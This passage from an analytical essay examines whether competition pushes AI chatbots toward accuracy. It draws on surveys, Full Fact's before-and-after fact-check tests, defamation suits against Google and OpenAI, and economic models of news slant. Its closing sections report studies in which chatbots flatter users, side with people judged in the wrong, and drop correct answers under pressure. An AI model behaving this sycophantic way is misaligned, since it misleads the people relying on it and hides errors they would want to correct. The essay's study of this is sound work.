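- Apptopia (2026), which measures apps, estimated in February that about 20% of AI users had at least two in use. This misses anyone who opens the second chatbot in a browser.

Zou's 43% is the best estimate of real reliance on more than one chatbot, at least for the United States. But it includes people who use different chatbots for different tasks, such as Claude for code and ChatGPT for recipes. They may never see two answers to the same question. Without a second answer to compare, they get no more feedback than someone who uses one chatbot. A New Yorker who bought both the Journal and the World in 1898, by contrast, got two accounts of the same explosion.

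Participants in *One Is Not Enough* compared chatbots directly by checking important information with a second model. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. The study doesn't show how common this is, and the check is less reliable when the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

A second chatbot does not necessarily take business from the first either. Apptopia measured how long people spent in their usual app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. In every pairing but one, people kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who added Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. They may have moved because of accuracy, but the figures don't distinguish that from other reasons, such as wanting help with programming.

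Zhang had no such data in 2024 and relied on evidence about search engines, citing in a footnote a 2009 study of 14.2 million search users. Half of them had switched engines at least once during a search session, and about two-thirds had used different engines in different sessions. Zhang inferred that people could switch between chatbots just as easily and wrote that competition there is "only a click away", borrowing the phrase from a letter by Google's chief executive.

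This was about right as a forecast of how many people would try a second chatbot, but it is less useful for predicting whether they would punish errors. The search engines of 2009 returned a page of links, so users could see at once that the right page was missing and could type the same few words into another engine. A chatbot's wrong answer looks like a complete one. The later history of search also counts against the argument, because despite the frequent switching in 2009, an American court ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, in part by paying to be the default on phones and browsers.

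Software developers come closer to the customers Zhang has in mind. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that apps built on language models commonly used several models at once. A developer can run the same task on two models and measure which does better. Ordinary users could also ask two models the same question, but they rarely have the correct answer to check the responses against.

### Who uses chatbots for news, and who checks

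The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism has the broadest surveys of how people use chatbots for news. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people did so weekly in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% called AI their main source of news. Overall, 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users did, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may lead people to trust them, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them.

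Trust is even higher among people who rely on AI for information. Simon reports that 75% of people in the nine-country survey who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. But when asked for their main reasons for using AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. A company competing for these customers gains more by making its answers faster than by making them more accurate, unless the errors become obvious.

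Both 42% and 4% are cited as measures of how often chatbot users follow links to original news sources, but the two figures describe different populations and different behaviour. The 4% is the share of people who say they always or often click through, out of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, including the 91% who do not use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) explains that the figure is low largely because so few people use chatbots this way. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the correct base in the body, but its opening summary puts the 4% straight after a figure for active users, which makes it easy to misread.

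If all the frequent clickers are among the 9% who use chatbots for news in those markets, they make up about 44% (four-ninths) of that group. The 4% and 9% are rounded, so the true share could be from 37% to 53%. The 42% is the share of chatbot news users who ask follow-up questions, not the share who click. By coincidence, it is also the share who use chatbots for more depth or explanation.

So frequent clicking is roughly ten times as common among users as you might infer from the 4%. But people were describing their own habits and may have overstated them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study for the Association of Online Publishers that found less interest. In that study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% of people shown a Google search page with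 an AI summary. Publishers lose income when people don't click, so they have reason to publicise a low figure.

Clicking is also a weak measure of checking. Of the chatbot users who click through, 44% do so to verify the news, 51% to get more detail and 43% to find out about the source. If the 44% figure also holds for frequent clickers, about a fifth of people who get news from chatbots open a source regularly to check what they have been told.

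### Can people recognise a wrong answer?

Users notice some errors. When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about chatbots, the two most common complaints were hallucination and overly strict content filters. But people can complain only about the hallucinations they notice, and the complaint about hallucination applied to every product. Respondents were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had done badly in its first NewsGuard test.

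Experiments can show how many errors people miss, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people research products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a language model. People with the language model finished faster and were more satisfied. Their decisions were as accurate as those of the search engine users when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, participants who saw colour-coded highlighting on passages that might be incorrect spotted far more of the errors.

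Fluent explanations make it harder for people to identify inaccurate chatbots. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

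In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. A company could therefore help its users judge answers better by having its chatbot admit doubt, but the chatbot might then look worse than a rival that always sounds sure.

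Citations should help by giving users something to check, but they can also reassure the majority who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

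Zhang is more hopeful, partly because readers in one experiment distrusted headlines that they attributed to AI. But they distrusted the true ones too. Such general suspicion protects people from some falsehoods, but it doesn't help the more accurate producer, because someone who discounts every chatbot's answers equally has no reason to prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes.

Brand reputations don't give users much guidance either. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini and 12% each Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands were below 10%, largely because few people had heard of them. Consumers also rate ChatGPT and Gemini, the two largest chatbots, as the most accurate, according to eMarketer's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead*.

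Experience may partly correct this. Among people who ranked both products in Zou's survey, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. However, Zou was mainly interested in whether people trusted a company with their private information, and people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it.

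Greater accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to notice. Zhang quotes researchers who warn that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and its wary users check half of all answers and so catch 50 errors. If the company cuts the errors to ten and users relax, checking one answer in twenty, they will catch one error in every 2,000 answers. The users are still much better off, because they now believe about ten falsehoods per 1,000 answers instead of 50. But the company now hears about very few of its mistakes, and would lose hardly any customers by not fixing the last ten.

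### When a careful minority is enough

Zhang replies that a critical minority is enough, because a company that fears losing it will improve the product for everyone. People who get news from chatbots do seem unusually careful. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. About a third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot how reliable a source is, and 35% use it to bring together stories from different outlets. They also have other sources at hand. eMarketer's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google. Asking another chatbot takes less than a minute and is usually free, whereas a reader in 1898 had to buy another paper.

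Zhang also cites research showing that ordinary people are, on average, quite good at telling high-quality news sources from poor ones. That skill is less useful with a chatbot, because its good and bad answers appear under the same name. For uncritical users, Zhang proposes transparency rules and lessons in using AI.

A critical minority of customers can protect the rest if the company has to give everyone the same product. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million subscribers who each bring in $100 of profit a year. Five per cent of them, or 500,000, are critical, and half of those will leave if the company does nothing about invented sources. Losing them would cost the company $25 million a year. Adding a checking step for all subscribers, at $2 each, costs $20 million, so the company does it. The other 9.5 million subscribers also get better answers, though they hadn't noticed a problem.

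This protection covers only the kinds of error that critical users come across. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Programmers are demanding customers because they soon find out whether a program runs, so a company that wants to keep them will improve the code its chatbot writes. That may not improve its answers about a minor politician or a rare disease, because the few people who could spot the mistakes have no reason to ask.

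If all of a chatbot's critical users move to another, the first company loses some income, but its remaining customers are less likely to notice the next error. The threat of losing critical users therefore disciplines the company more than their absence does. A newspaper was in a similar position when its most careful readers cancelled, but they could still pick up a copy and write to a rival about the errors they found.

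Personalised answers can remove this protection. A chatbot company can give different users different answers, whereas the Sun-Times could not have recommended real books to readers who knew Isabel Allende's work and invented ones to the rest. If the company in the example could identify the 500,000 critical subscribers, it could run the extra check for them alone, while the remaining subscribers kept getting invented sources. That would cost $1 million instead of $20 million and prevent the same $25 million loss of profit.

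Companies could save money by sending users who rarely question answers to a cheaper model, though this is not a documented practice. Stored memory could reveal which users check sources or correct mistakes. The savings could be large, since Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Opus 5.5 is forty times its price for the same amount from Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Momentic. A company could also sort users without studying their behaviour, by reserving its most careful model for paying customers. About a third of ChatGPT's users and fewer than a fifth of Gemini's have a paid plan.

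Random variation between answers is less of a threat than personalisation, because every user benefits if the company makes an error rarer for all of them. Personalisation is most harmful when it affects which users get the improvement, or when it fits an answer to what the user already believes, so that even a critical user sees nothing to object to.

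## Who corrects a chatbot, and whom does the correction reach?

Critical users can protect other people only if somebody else learns what they found. When a San Antonio reporter recognised her own work in Jayson Blair's article, her editor could complain about a text that every New York Times reader could see. A person who finds an error in a chatbot's answer has only their own copy of it. This makes it harder to meet the second condition for market discipline, that people can trace an error to its producer.

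Newspapers faced a *correction market* of rivals, fact-checkers and auditors who gained readers, income or standing by exposing other people's errors. Chatbots face one too, since NewsGuard and the European broadcasters publish chatbots' failures. But these outsiders see very little of what chatbots produce.

### What outsiders cannot see

The World could find out what the Journal had printed by buying a copy, but Google's staff cannot read the answers that ChatGPT gives its users. If they ask ChatGPT their own questions, as NewsGuard and the broadcasters do, they will find only the errors those questions happen to produce. A falsehood about a small-town builder could reach everyone who asks about that builder without any tester seeing it.

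Because a chatbot's answers vary, a company investigating a complaint may ask the same question and get a correct answer. People with a serious complaint therefore have to collect evidence. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over statements about him in its AI Overviews. He has named people who he says saw the same or similar results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

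A chatbot also has no public archive like the one in which the New York Times found Blair's other fabrications, so an outsider who finds one false answer cannot look up the rest. The company may have kept the conversations, but it has less reason to search them than the Times had to search its archive.

Those stored conversations could in principle let chatbot companies correct errors better than newspapers did. Newspapers rarely corrected their factual errors, and when they did, they couldn't know whether the readers of the original saw the correction. A chatbot company could find the users who received a false answer and write to them. But in their replies to Full Fact and NPR, the companies talked about improving later answers, and none mentioned telling the people who had received the earlier ones.

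For now, a misled user is most likely to learn the truth by asking again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better response if the user asks it to look at the evidence again. But someone who believed the first answer has no reason to do that.

### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact tested how published corrections affect chatbots' later answers. From February 2026, its reporters routinely wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about a claim they were checking. They put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors.

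The list behind that number has 33 entries from before publication and six from after it. Several models often got the same claim wrong, so the 33 entries cover 60 wrong answers, 23 of them from Grok. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from these counts. About four in five entries concern pictures or videos, which the models often mistook for real or placed in the wrong country.

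The table shows the cases for which Full Fact describes what happened next.

| Subject | Wrong before the fact check | After the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake picture of a broken Ryanair window | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three corrected |
| Campaign video mistaken for an election celebration | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both corrected |
| Lease notice said to show early plans for a government office | Grok | Corrected |
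| Fake picture of burning ambulances | Grok | Corrected |
| Invented confrontation in the House of Commons | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Corrected |
| Fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok corrected; both Gemini models still wrong |
| Real footage of a 2020 market fire | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Still wrong |
| Footage of a 2025 march, passed off as one in 2026 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
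| Fake video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Still wrong |
| Fake picture of a human chain in Iran | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |
| Rumour that Britain had banned New York's mayor | Grok invented a quotation | Quotation gone, new error added |

In the last case, Grok correctly rejected the rumour that Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani from Britain, but it falsely attributed a remark about the country to Mamdani. After the fact check, Grok dropped the remark and denied that Mamdani was the mayor of New York.

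Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the articles prompted those corrections. The other corrections could be due to ordinary variation between a chatbot's answers. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it checked without publishing the results.

The companies objected to Full Fact's use of an API, which software developers use to send questions directly to a model. Full Fact chose it because it couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps. OpenAI said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. It also pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. That could matter a good deal, because most of the errors were about pictures and videos, and a model that can't open a link may be guessing. X, which Full Fact approached about Grok, did not reply.

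Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and two of the three did come from an older generation. But the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave seven of the 60 wrong answers and made two of the five errors that survived a fact check. Google also retested the claims on Gemini's public website and reported that Gemini consistently debunked them. Full Fact's articles were already online by then, so the retest cannot show what Gemini's users were reading while the claims were spreading.

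### One repair for every later reader

A newspaper cannot change the copies it has sold, but a chatbot company can change its future answers. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a chatbot about a false story for 30 days, and the company corrects the answer after three days. Then 3,000 people get the false answer and 27,000 get the correct one. A newspaper that printed the story would have misinformed all 30,000 of its readers in one morning. The chatbot's advantage is smaller for breaking news, because most people may ask in the first three days.

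A chatbot can also pass on a correction that its user would never have found. Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found that source and summarised it for him. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. One good article could then correct the answers of several companies' chatbots without any of their users reading it.

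Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has fixed a fault or only the cases that somebody reported. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing a summary. This probably helped anyone who repeated them, because ordinary links failed less often than summaries in NPR's test. But Microsoft could have changed how Bing decides when to summarise disputed news, or just blocked a handful of searches. Bing had produced summaries for fewer than half of the test searches, so the missing summaries are weak evidence of a wider change.

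To find out whether Microsoft had fixed more than the tested cases, a tester would have to reword the same questions and ask about false stories that nobody had sent to the company. If the summaries had similar errors, Microsoft had fixed only the tested cases. NPR doesn't report such a test. The narrow fix is certainly cheaper. Blocking a few searches costs almost nothing, so a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would find it worthwhile even if no customer had threatened to leave. Google said it had updated some of the answers, but that doesn't show whether it made a broader fix either.

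Keene's case shows how an error might return in a different form. By his account, Google's AI stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. He complained three times, and he says Google privately apologised for an unknown error. In June 2026, he alleges, an AI Overview again said he was serving a life sentence. In September, other Overviews called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and said he had gone to prison for a conspiracy involving weapons. Keene denies ever being a drug kingpin or facing a weapons charge.

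Google had not answered the new allegations by mid-October, and no court has decided whether they are true. If they are, the company had more than a year's notice and still did not get its system to describe one man correctly. A newspaper has to retract a story only once, but a chatbot company has to change the process that generated the claim, and that process can generate a related one the next time somebody asks.

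### When the newspaper gets the blame

People may also blame the wrong producer for an error. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports a BBC survey that asked 2,000 British adults who is responsible when an AI system misreports the news. Thirty-six per cent said AI companies should ensure their answers are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. But 23% said news providers should take responsibility for content that carries their name, even if an AI summary introduced the error. When asked for their instinctive reaction, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible.

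These are opinions about responsibility, and the BBC did not measure whether anyone stopped reading an outlet because of a chatbot's mistake. Still, they suggest a weakness in market discipline. If a third of the people who notice an error hold it against the BBC, the chatbot company loses less income than it should, and the BBC is punished for a mistake it could not have prevented.

Chatbots give people many chances to make this mistake. Poor sourcing was the most common fault the broadcasters found. When one of them asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it cited a satirical segment on Radio France but linked to a video from the Telegraph. Keene alleges that Google attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia, whose article mentioned no such sentence. NPR describes research in which a team at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not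 support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these claims merely lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were invented.

A chatbot's answer is more convincing when it cites a source people trust. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain for the Association of Online Publishers. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, about 25% when they were neutral, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. The association has an interest in showing that AI companies need its members, but the pattern is very strong. In Klein and Leffler's terms, a chatbot that cites the BBC is borrowing collateral that the BBC built up over decades, and the BBC could lose some of it if the answer is wrong.

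This gives news outlets another reason to look for chatbots' errors. In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), Jean Philip De Tender of the European Broadcasting Union warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The Union published a toolkit for improving AI answers and is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. An outlet that can't stop chatbots from misusing its name can also try to keep its articles away from AI companies, as the BBC has done. ChatGPT, Britain's most widely used AI tool, appears to comply, according to the think tank IPPR's *Revealed*, so it lacks the country's most popular and trusted news outlet. That protects the BBC's name but deprives ChatGPT's users of a source that might have corrected other errors.

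### Who pays for the correction?

Fact-checking costs money, and most people who benefit from it don't pay. Once Full Fact shows that a picture is fake, anyone can repeat the finding for free. Economists call this a public good and expect markets to produce too little of it. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) apply this idea to news and the correction of falsehoods, and model what happens when AI comes between the producers and users of information.

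In the model, producers such as newspapers earn money only when people visit them, because visitors see advertisements. With the values that the two economists use to draw their graphs, and as long as nobody produces lies, the amount of new information is

*I* = (1 − *λ*) × *v* ÷ *c*

where *λ* is the share of people's search time that goes to AI systems and other intermediaries instead of to the producers, *v* is the value of new information to readers, and *c* measures the cost of producing it. Old information steadily becomes out of date, so society's stock of knowledge shrinks unless producers keep adding to it. The ratio of value to cost also depends on that stock. It is low when people know almost nothing, because reporters have nothing to build on, and low again when people know so much that another fact adds little.

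If *λ* rises from 20% to 40%, producers immediately create a quarter less new information, and the stock eventually settles about a fifth lower. If *λ* passes roughly 50%, the stock never settles above zero, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. They chose the numbers behind these results to draw curves, and they list *λ* among the quantities that researchers still need to measure. Few people yet rely on chatbots for news, though AI summaries in search engines also take visits from publishers.

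The second half of the model adds lies, which are cheaper to produce than the truth and which only some readers can recognise. With the same illustrative values, if half of readers can recognise lies and a lie costs half as much as a true report, producers publish only the truth. If AI reduces the cost of a lie to 40% of the cost of a true report, 56% of new information is false. AI may also help readers detect lies, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think its overall effect on detection is probably negative.

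The model implies that chatbots' errors now give people a reason to keep visiting the original sources. As chatbots become more accurate, fewer people will need to, and the sources will lose the income that pays for their reporting. When Grok used Full Fact's article to correct itself, its user got the benefit without having to open the article. That may be acceptable to a charity like Full Fact, but not to a newspaper that depends on visits for its income.

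Competition between AI companies could make this worse. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest, without working it out formally, that a monopolist would avoid taking so many visits that news production dried up, because it would need news later. Competing companies might each take as many visits as they could, since any company that held back would leave them to the others. Zhang's internal competition would then undermine the external competition that is supposed to check chatbots' answers.

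The model leaves out both subscriptions and reputation. In it, a producer that publishes a lie today loses no readers tomorrow, so the model excludes the pressure that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe. A field experiment by Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen (2025) with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that this omission matters. As Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet summarise it, greater concern about AI-generated misinformation reduced people's overall trust in news but increased demand for the most trusted sources.

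That result is encouraging for a newspaper with a good reputation. If fakes make people value it more, it has more to lose by being careless and perhaps more money to spend on checking. But an experiment with one prominent paper does not show that demand would rise for a lesser-known one, or rise enough to replace the visits lost to AI. It also does not show that people who worry about fakes will choose a more accurate chatbot.

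Some AI companies pay for reporting directly. IPPR mentions the Guardian as one of the publishers with a licensing agreement. Publishers seeking compensation through American competition law have done badly. Penske, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg sued Google over the effect of AI Overviews on their business. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that a federal judge ruled for Google in both cases in September 2026, finding that the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement.

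### Suing over an answer

A lawsuit can make an error expensive when customers don't, though courts are not part of market discipline. Newspapers have long faced libel suits, in which the person suing has to show that a damaging statement about them reached somebody else. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in New York Times v. Sullivan, an American public official or public figure also has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

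Section 230, a US law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) why the law does not protect content that an AI system generates itself. People have therefore begun to sue AI companies.

| Case | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won in a Georgia court in May 2025 |
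| Starbuck v. Meta | Settled by October 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint in October |

None of the four had ended in a court award of damages. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped the case, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes it as settled. Both can be true, since people usually drop a case once they settle it. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* reports that a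 solar company in Minnesota has sued Google for falsely naming it as a defendant in another lawsuit.

These cases are harder to prove than newspaper libel because chatbot answers are private. Courts presume that somebody read an article published in a periodical. Adams (2026) cites that rule in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the ruling that let Starbuck's second case continue. Starbuck had no print run to use as evidence, so he described two unnamed people who had asked him about false claims they got from Google's AI. He also relied on an answer from the AI that put the number of users given falsehoods about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this answer from the chatbot while alleging that nearly everything else it produced was made up.

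Judge Adams accepted the figure for now because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. Starbuck will need better evidence later, which the judge warned may be hard to get. If Google keeps records of who received which answers, the lawsuit could force the company to produce them, whereas customers and rivals could not.

Proving actual malice is harder still. The plaintiff has to show what somebody responsible for the publication knew. At a newspaper, that is usually a reporter or an editor who read the story before it went to press, but nobody at Google reads an answer before the user does. In Walters v. OpenAI, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI knew its chatbot could invent things. The court required evidence that somebody there had a way of knowing this particular answer would probably be false, and found none.

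Starbuck and Keene try to overcome this by showing that they had told Google. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's lawyers received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over date from 14 August or later. If courts accept the argument, companies will have a strong reason to act on complaints, but this will do less for people who never find out what a chatbot has said about them.

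Warnings can also protect a company from liability. OpenAI won against Walters partly because it had shown users a disclaimer about errors, and Google makes a similar argument in both of its cases. Zhang treated OpenAI's warnings as a sign that the market was already pushing companies to reduce errors. But a warning that helps defeat a lawsuit also makes it cheaper for the company to leave the errors in place. Neither judge in Google's cases has decided how much its disclaimers count, because the two sides have not yet established who saw them.

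Even a successful libel suit addresses only falsehoods that harm an identifiable person or company. Nobody can sue for libel over most of the errors on Full Fact's list, such as those about a fake photograph of the Earth or a record number of roundabouts.

Within that limit, a German court has gone further than the American ones. Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to ASIS International, the court in Munich held that the Overviews contain Google's own "independent, new, and substantive statements", which only Google can correct. It ordered Google to remove the false statements or pay a fine. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google is contesting the ruling.

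## Does competition reward chatbots for truth or for approval?

A court can order Google to correct a false statement. Without such an order, the fourth condition for market discipline applies: a company will fix a type of error only if fixing it costs less than leaving it. The cost of fixing it includes engineers' time and any business lost from customers who like the corrected answers less. If people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, or one that guesses when it should admit ignorance, competition makes accuracy more expensive.

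### Readers who like to be agreed with

Economists first studied this possibility in newspapers. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, readers want the truth, and newspapers slant their reports to look accurate. Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) instead assumes that readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs.

Newspapers in this model slant the news by choosing which true details to print. In an example from Mullainathan and Shleifer's 2004 draft, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, and two newspapers slant the story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession fears grow" above a picture of a queue for benefits. The other runs "Turnaround in sight" and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

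Suppose the data point to a value *d*, and the paper adds a slant *s*, so that its report is *n* = *d* + *s*. A reader who believes the value is *b* and pays a price *P* gets a benefit of

*U* = *ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *ū* is the value of reading the news at all. The second term is the loss from slant, since even a biased reader dislikes blatant distortion, and *χ* measures how strong that dislike is. The third is the loss from hearing unwelcome news, and *φ* measures how much the reader minds it.

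A paper that wants to please this reader chooses the slant that makes the two costs together as small as possible. A little more slant raises the first cost at a rate of 2*χs* and lowers the second at a rate of 2*φ*(*b* − *d* − *s*). The best slant is where these rates are equal:

*s* = *φ* ÷ (*χ* + *φ*) × (*b* − *d*)

The newspaper therefore moves its report a fixed fraction of the way from the data to its readers' belief. If the data suggest 1% economic growth, readers expect 3%, and they dislike slant and unwelcome news equally, the report will imply 2% growth.

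An honest rival would have to charge 2 less than this paper to compete for its readers. With *χ* and *φ* both equal to 1, the slanted report reduces the reader's utility by 1 + 1 = 2, while an honest report reduces it by 4, all from unwelcome news. When all readers share a belief, two papers therefore choose the same slant as a monopolist would, and compete only by cutting their prices. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects such as crime and foreign countries, where readers tend to agree. If readers want only the facts, so that *φ* is zero, neither a monopolist nor two rivals will slant anything.

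### When readers disagree

Suppose that readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that the data point to 0. A single paper trying to sell to everyone reports 0. In the model, two rival papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, further out than any reader's beliefs. With the same equal weights, they report −0.75 and 0.75.

Price competition gives newspapers an extra reason to exaggerate. Similar papers have to undercut each other to win the readers in the middle, while papers that differ more can both charge more. This incentive may not apply to chatbots that people use for free.

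In this example, competition has made the average reader's news less accurate but has helped anyone who reads both papers. Suppose there are ten facts about the economy, six encouraging and four discouraging. The optimistic paper leaves out some of the discouraging facts and the pessimistic paper leaves out some of the encouraging ones, but a person who reads both sees all ten. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite the Lewinsky scandal, in which left-leaning newspapers looked for details that excused President Clinton and right-leaning ones looked for details that condemned him. They conclude that accuracy depends more on readers having different beliefs than on competition itself.

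### A slant for each user

In the model, a chatbot that tailors its answers to each user treats every user as a separate market with a single belief. Competing chatbots would offer that user lower prices or better features, but the same slant.

Personal slant could be milder than the slant of two opposed newspapers. In the example above, a user with a belief of 1 would get an answer of 0.5, and a user with a belief of 0 would get an unslanted one. Either user would have read a newspaper slanted to 0.75 or −0.75.

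But users would lose the ability to compare answers with different slants. An optimist who asks three chatbots about the economy may get three optimistic answers that all omit the same discouraging facts. Only pessimists would get the answer that includes those facts. The optimist could ask again while pretending to be a pessimist, but would first have to suspect a slant. Users who don't notice slant don't mind it, which amounts to a lower *χ*. As *χ* approaches zero, the best answer for the company approaches what the user already believes.

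Chatbots adjust their answers in this way to some extent. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side. With no special instructions, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts. On three sets of questions in which the user first stated a view, it chose the answer matching that view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a neutral model.

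### Do people prefer the chatbot that agrees?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to the team's 2025 preprint. The two groups described their chatbots as objective about equally often.

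The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared approval with condemnation. A balanced chatbot might have appealed to users more than the condemning one did. Personal conflicts also have no factual answer that the user could later check.

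*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to a market choice because it includes a neutral option. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Over 45% chose one of the other two, which would be a large market for a company offering less sycophantic chatbots.

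Naveed and Fain tested accuracy as well as approval. They compared four versions of the same model. One had no instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic, and one "objective", meaning it should put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. All four scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test. On another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the versions differed greatly in how often they ended up with the right one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of five.

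| Instructions | Right answers after pressure | Ratings from users |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | Satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| None | 60% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | No significant difference from none |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | No significant difference from none |

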